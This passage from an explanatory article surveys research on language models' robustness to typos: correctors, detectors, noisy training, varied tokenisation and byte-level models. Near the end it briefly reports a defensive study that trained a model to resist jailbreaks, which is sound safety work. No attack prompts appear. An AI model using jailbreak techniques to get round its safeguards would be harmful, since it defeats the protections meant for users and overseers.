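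Zhu and colleagues also used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to rewrite the prompts. On BoolQ with neighbouring-key errors, accuracy rose from 72% to 80%, about the clean score. In the other three cases it didn't change. The mathematics result is odd. The 70B model lost only about a point when it answered problems with neighbouring-key errors itself, so it could evidently handle them, yet its corrections recovered none of the 21 points lost to such errors in this test. A company that can afford to run the larger model on every prompt might do better to use it for the answers.

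These results provide little evidence about the best available correctors. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 only on answering questions, and no one appears to have published a test of a frontier model as the corrector. Such a model would probably restore ordinary words very well, but it couldn't recover a mistyped number that can't be inferred from the rest of the prompt.

### How a correction can do more harm than a typo

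Zhu and colleagues also built a program that looks for suspicious words one at a time. It checks how rare the word is, how improbable a small language model rates it in context, and how many tokens it takes up for its length. In the main version, a word counts as a typo if most of these signs point that way. The detector's F1 score was between 0.77 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

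P is the share of flagged words that really contain typos, and R is the share of typos that the program flags.

The program was better at finding typos than at correcting them. It replaced each flagged word with the most common dictionary word within two edits, which restored the original 67% of the time. At this typo rate, a 50-word mathematics problem has about five typos. If the program restores each one independently, it restores all five in only about 14% of problems (0.67^5). Correction didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of eight combinations of model and benchmark, and it significantly reduced accuracy in one.

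A program like this could easily turn "tabelt" into "table", which is also within two edits and is a more common word than "tablet". Zhu and colleagues argue that such a mistake is worse than the typo, because it removes the odd fragments that signal something is wrong. The danger is greatest with rare words. If a corrector replaces a misspelt drug name with the name of another drug, the model may give a clear and confident answer about the wrong medicine. A developer could reduce this risk by giving the model the original text along with the correction, or by asking the user to confirm the correction.

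Spelling correction may be more useful for search. Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, using embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can find texts with similar meanings. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) replaced 10% of the characters in search queries at random, which damages about 41% of five-letter words. Nine embedding models kept 56% to 77% of their search quality, compared with 92% to 97% when the researchers removed 10% of the words instead. The researchers expect spelling correction to help embedding models more than language models, whose output degrades more gently.

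### Training on misspelt text

Developers can also put typos in the training data. Tao and colleagues gave two Qwen2.5 models extra training in sorting news articles by topic and judging whether film reviews were positive. One copy of each model trained on clean text, and another on text that included random character errors. Each cell shows the accuracy of the copy trained on clean text, then the accuracy of the copy trained with errors.

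| Model and task | Clean input | 5% of characters wrong | 30% of characters wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, news | 67 → 68 | 68 → 65 | 46 → 59 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, reviews | 90 → 87 | 85 → 83 | 57 → 62 |
| 7 billion parameters, news | 76 → 72 | 78 → 73 | 61 → 66 |
| 7 billion parameters, reviews | 91 → 91 | 88 → 89 | 55 → 74 |

Tao and colleagues say the training preserved accuracy on clean text, but this accuracy fell by 3 or 4 points in two of the four cases. The large gains came when 30% of characters were wrong, which damages about 83% of five-letter words. At 5%, still about twice the error rate of phone typing, the copy trained with errors did worse in three of the four cases. The small differences may be due to chance, but these results show no sign that the training helps people who make an ordinary number of typos.

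More encouragingly, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that typos in training examples mostly improved accuracy, whereas wrong labels did a lot of damage.

Suresh and colleagues asked which misspelt examples are most useful for training. Using their small model that reads single characters, they sorted stories with typos into ten groups by the energy score described earlier, which measures how unfamiliar a text is to the model. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each group. The training penalised mistakes in predicting the rest of the text but not mistakes in predicting the typos, so that the model would learn to read typos without producing them.

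Copies trained on stories above the 70th percentile for unfamiliarity ended with a prediction error more than 3% lower than the copy trained on the most familiar group. They also matched that copy's result in two-thirds as many training steps. The energy score seems to be a useful way to choose training examples. But every copy was trained on typos, so the comparison shows which typos are most useful for training, not whether the model learned anything beyond reading typos.

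### Varying how words are split

Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, or BPE. To build the list of tokens, a program starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often. It might merge "t" and "h" into "th", and later "th" and "e" into "the". The tokeniser applies these merges in the same order to any new text, so a word is always split the same way.

BPE-dropout skips some of the merges at random during training. A model might see "tablet" sometimes as one token and sometimes as "tab" and "let", and so learn that both versions mean the same thing. It gets used to fragments without needing to see any typos.

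Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested similar methods on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using word puzzles such as finding the word that ends in "o". After ordinary training, the model solved 94.0% of the puzzles with the usual splits and 64.2% with random ones. With some settings, training on varied splits reduced that loss from about 30 points to less than 1. This training doesn't make the finished model slower.

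Puzzles about letters are an unusually hard test, though. Splitting the questions into many more pieces lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama by only 1.2 points on everyday physical problems (PIQA) and 3.6 points on choosing the best continuation of a text (HellaSwag). In tests by Zhu and colleagues, an instruction-tuned version lost 17 and 12 points on the same benchmarks when one word in ten had a neighbouring-key error. The set-ups differed, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that unusual splitting alone causes only a small part of the damage. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) likewise concludes that language models handle unusual splits of correctly spelt text well. If so, BPE-dropout can't recover much accuracy on ordinary questions.

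Training on varied splits can also make a model much worse at predicting normally split text. When Steger and colleagues trained a very small model this way from scratch, its perplexity on such text (lower is better) rose from 29.8 to 53.1. Using varied splits only at the end of training may not work either. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) tested the method on smaller models for languages with little training data. It usually worked best when used throughout training, and using it only in the final stage sometimes gave worse results than fixed splits.

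*LiteToken* (2026) instead removes tokens from the list. BPE creates fragments such as "sembly" while building "assembly", and keeps them even though they rarely occur on their own. A model learns little about these fragments, but a typo such as "asssembly" can produce one. Removing them reduced the loss from typos from 1.78% to 0.82% for Qwen3 8B and from 0.98% to 0.29% for Qwen3 32B. The researchers chose typos that would produce such fragments, so the benefit for typos in general is probably smaller.

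### Models that read bytes or characters

A more radical fix is to remove the tokeniser. Some models instead read bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes up one byte, so the input becomes several times longer and needs much more computation. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) describes a model that avoids most of this extra computation by grouping bytes into patches. Small networks convert between bytes and patches, and a large network that operates on the patches does most of the processing.

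The table compares its accuracy on HellaSwag with that of two token-based Llama models of similar size. The average covers five kinds of change, including writing everything in capitals.

| Input | Tokens, same amount of data | Bytes | Tokens, 16 times more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| 10% of characters deleted | 53.8 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| Characters repeated | 57.0 | 66.6 | 61.5 |
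| Average of five changes | 56.9 | 64.3 | 64.3 |

The byte model was more robust than the token model trained on the same amount of data, but a token model trained on more data matched it on average. Deleting characters, the change most like a typo, lowered the byte model's score by 22 points, compared with 25 for the token model trained on the same amount of data. On a separate spelling task, the byte model scored 99.9% and that same token model 1.1%. A model can therefore spell almost perfectly and still do badly when letters are missing. Deleting a tenth of all characters is severe, and people would struggle with some of those questions too. But if the tokeniser were the main cause of the weakness, reading bytes should have removed much more of the loss.

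Tao and colleagues found a larger benefit in embedding models. With 10% of characters replaced, a model that reads characters kept 70% of its performance on clean text, while three that read tokens kept 53% on average. The character model's loss was about a third smaller, although the models also differed in their earlier training. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports that byte models beat token-based Llama 3.2 models of similar size on both clean and noisy text, so a model can be more robust without being less accurate on clean text.

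Converting an existing model into a byte model is harder. "Byte Latent Transformer" reports that a byte model built from the trained parts of Llama 3.1 scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with Llama's 66.3, and 66.6 on easy science questions, compared with 83.4. The paper suggests that better training could narrow the gap. For now, a developer who wants a byte model probably has to train one from scratch.

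### Whether a patch for typos helps with anything else

If training on typos makes a model better only at reading typos, the training has raised the model's score without improving its generalisation. If the model also gets better at handling rare topics, unusual wording or jailbreaks, its failures on those inputs and on typos probably share a cause, which would support the diagnostic reading.

Early evidence suggested that training on noisy text has a narrow effect. Belinkov and Bisk found in 2017 that training a translation system on one kind of noise did little to help with other kinds. Tao and colleagues found the same in embedding models, where training on character errors helped only with character errors.

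Their results for language models are different. They measured how much noise changes a model's prediction of the next token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the model's probabilities for the next token after clean and noisy text, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The result is 0 if the predictions are identical and about 0.69 if they have nothing in common. With 10% of characters wrong, the average fell from 0.30 to 0.17 after extra training on character errors. Training on word-level noise also lowered it to 0.17, so training on one kind of noise evidently helped with the other.

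This is the best recent evidence of transfer, but it gives the diagnostic reading only limited support. Both kinds of noise damage the text itself, and Tao and colleagues didn't test paraphrases or changes of content. Some of the improvement might come from the extra training and not from the noise in it. A model can also score well on the measure with stable but bad predictions, and one that ignored its input would score a perfect 0. In one of their other experiments, training seemed to make a model more robust to noise while its accuracy on the task fell to nearly zero.

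Steger and colleagues tested on a small scale whether training on varied splits helps with real changes in the text. They trained a very small model this way from scratch and evaluated it on *TokSuite*, with mixed results. Accuracy rose from 29% to 41% on keyboard errors and from 35% to 50% on historical spellings, but it fell from 59% to 41% on contractions and from 35% to 24% on web search queries. The overall score dropped slightly. The keyboard result fits an increase from 12 to 17 correct answers out of 41, which could be chance.

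Suresh and colleagues come closest to linking ordinary noise with safety. They trained Llama 3.1 8B so that its internal features on successful jailbreaks became more like those on failed ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, with almost no loss on MMLU. They then used the same method, with new training, on questions about error-filled speech transcripts, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 49.5% to 58.3%.

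The paper describes this as generalising to natural distribution shifts, but the model was trained separately for each problem, so the results show only that the method carries over. The paper doesn't report whether the version trained on transcripts also resisted jailbreaks better. That version also improved on clean text, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the gap between clean and noisy text shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.6. Most of the gain on noisy text was probably general improvement at the task, such as learning to give answers in the expected form.

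A better experiment would give one copy of a model extra training on text with typos and another copy the same training on clean text. It would then test both copies on typos, paraphrases, unfamiliar subjects and jailbreaks. If the copy trained on typos did better on all of them, that would support the diagnostic reading.

The opposite result would be less decisive because removing a symptom doesn't show that it meant nothing, as with the fever drug in the earlier comparison. Patches can also make models harder to compare. After the noise training by Tao and colleagues, the spread between language models in their responses to character errors rose from 4.9% of the average to about 12%. Differences between patched models may therefore partly reflect how well the patch worked on each.
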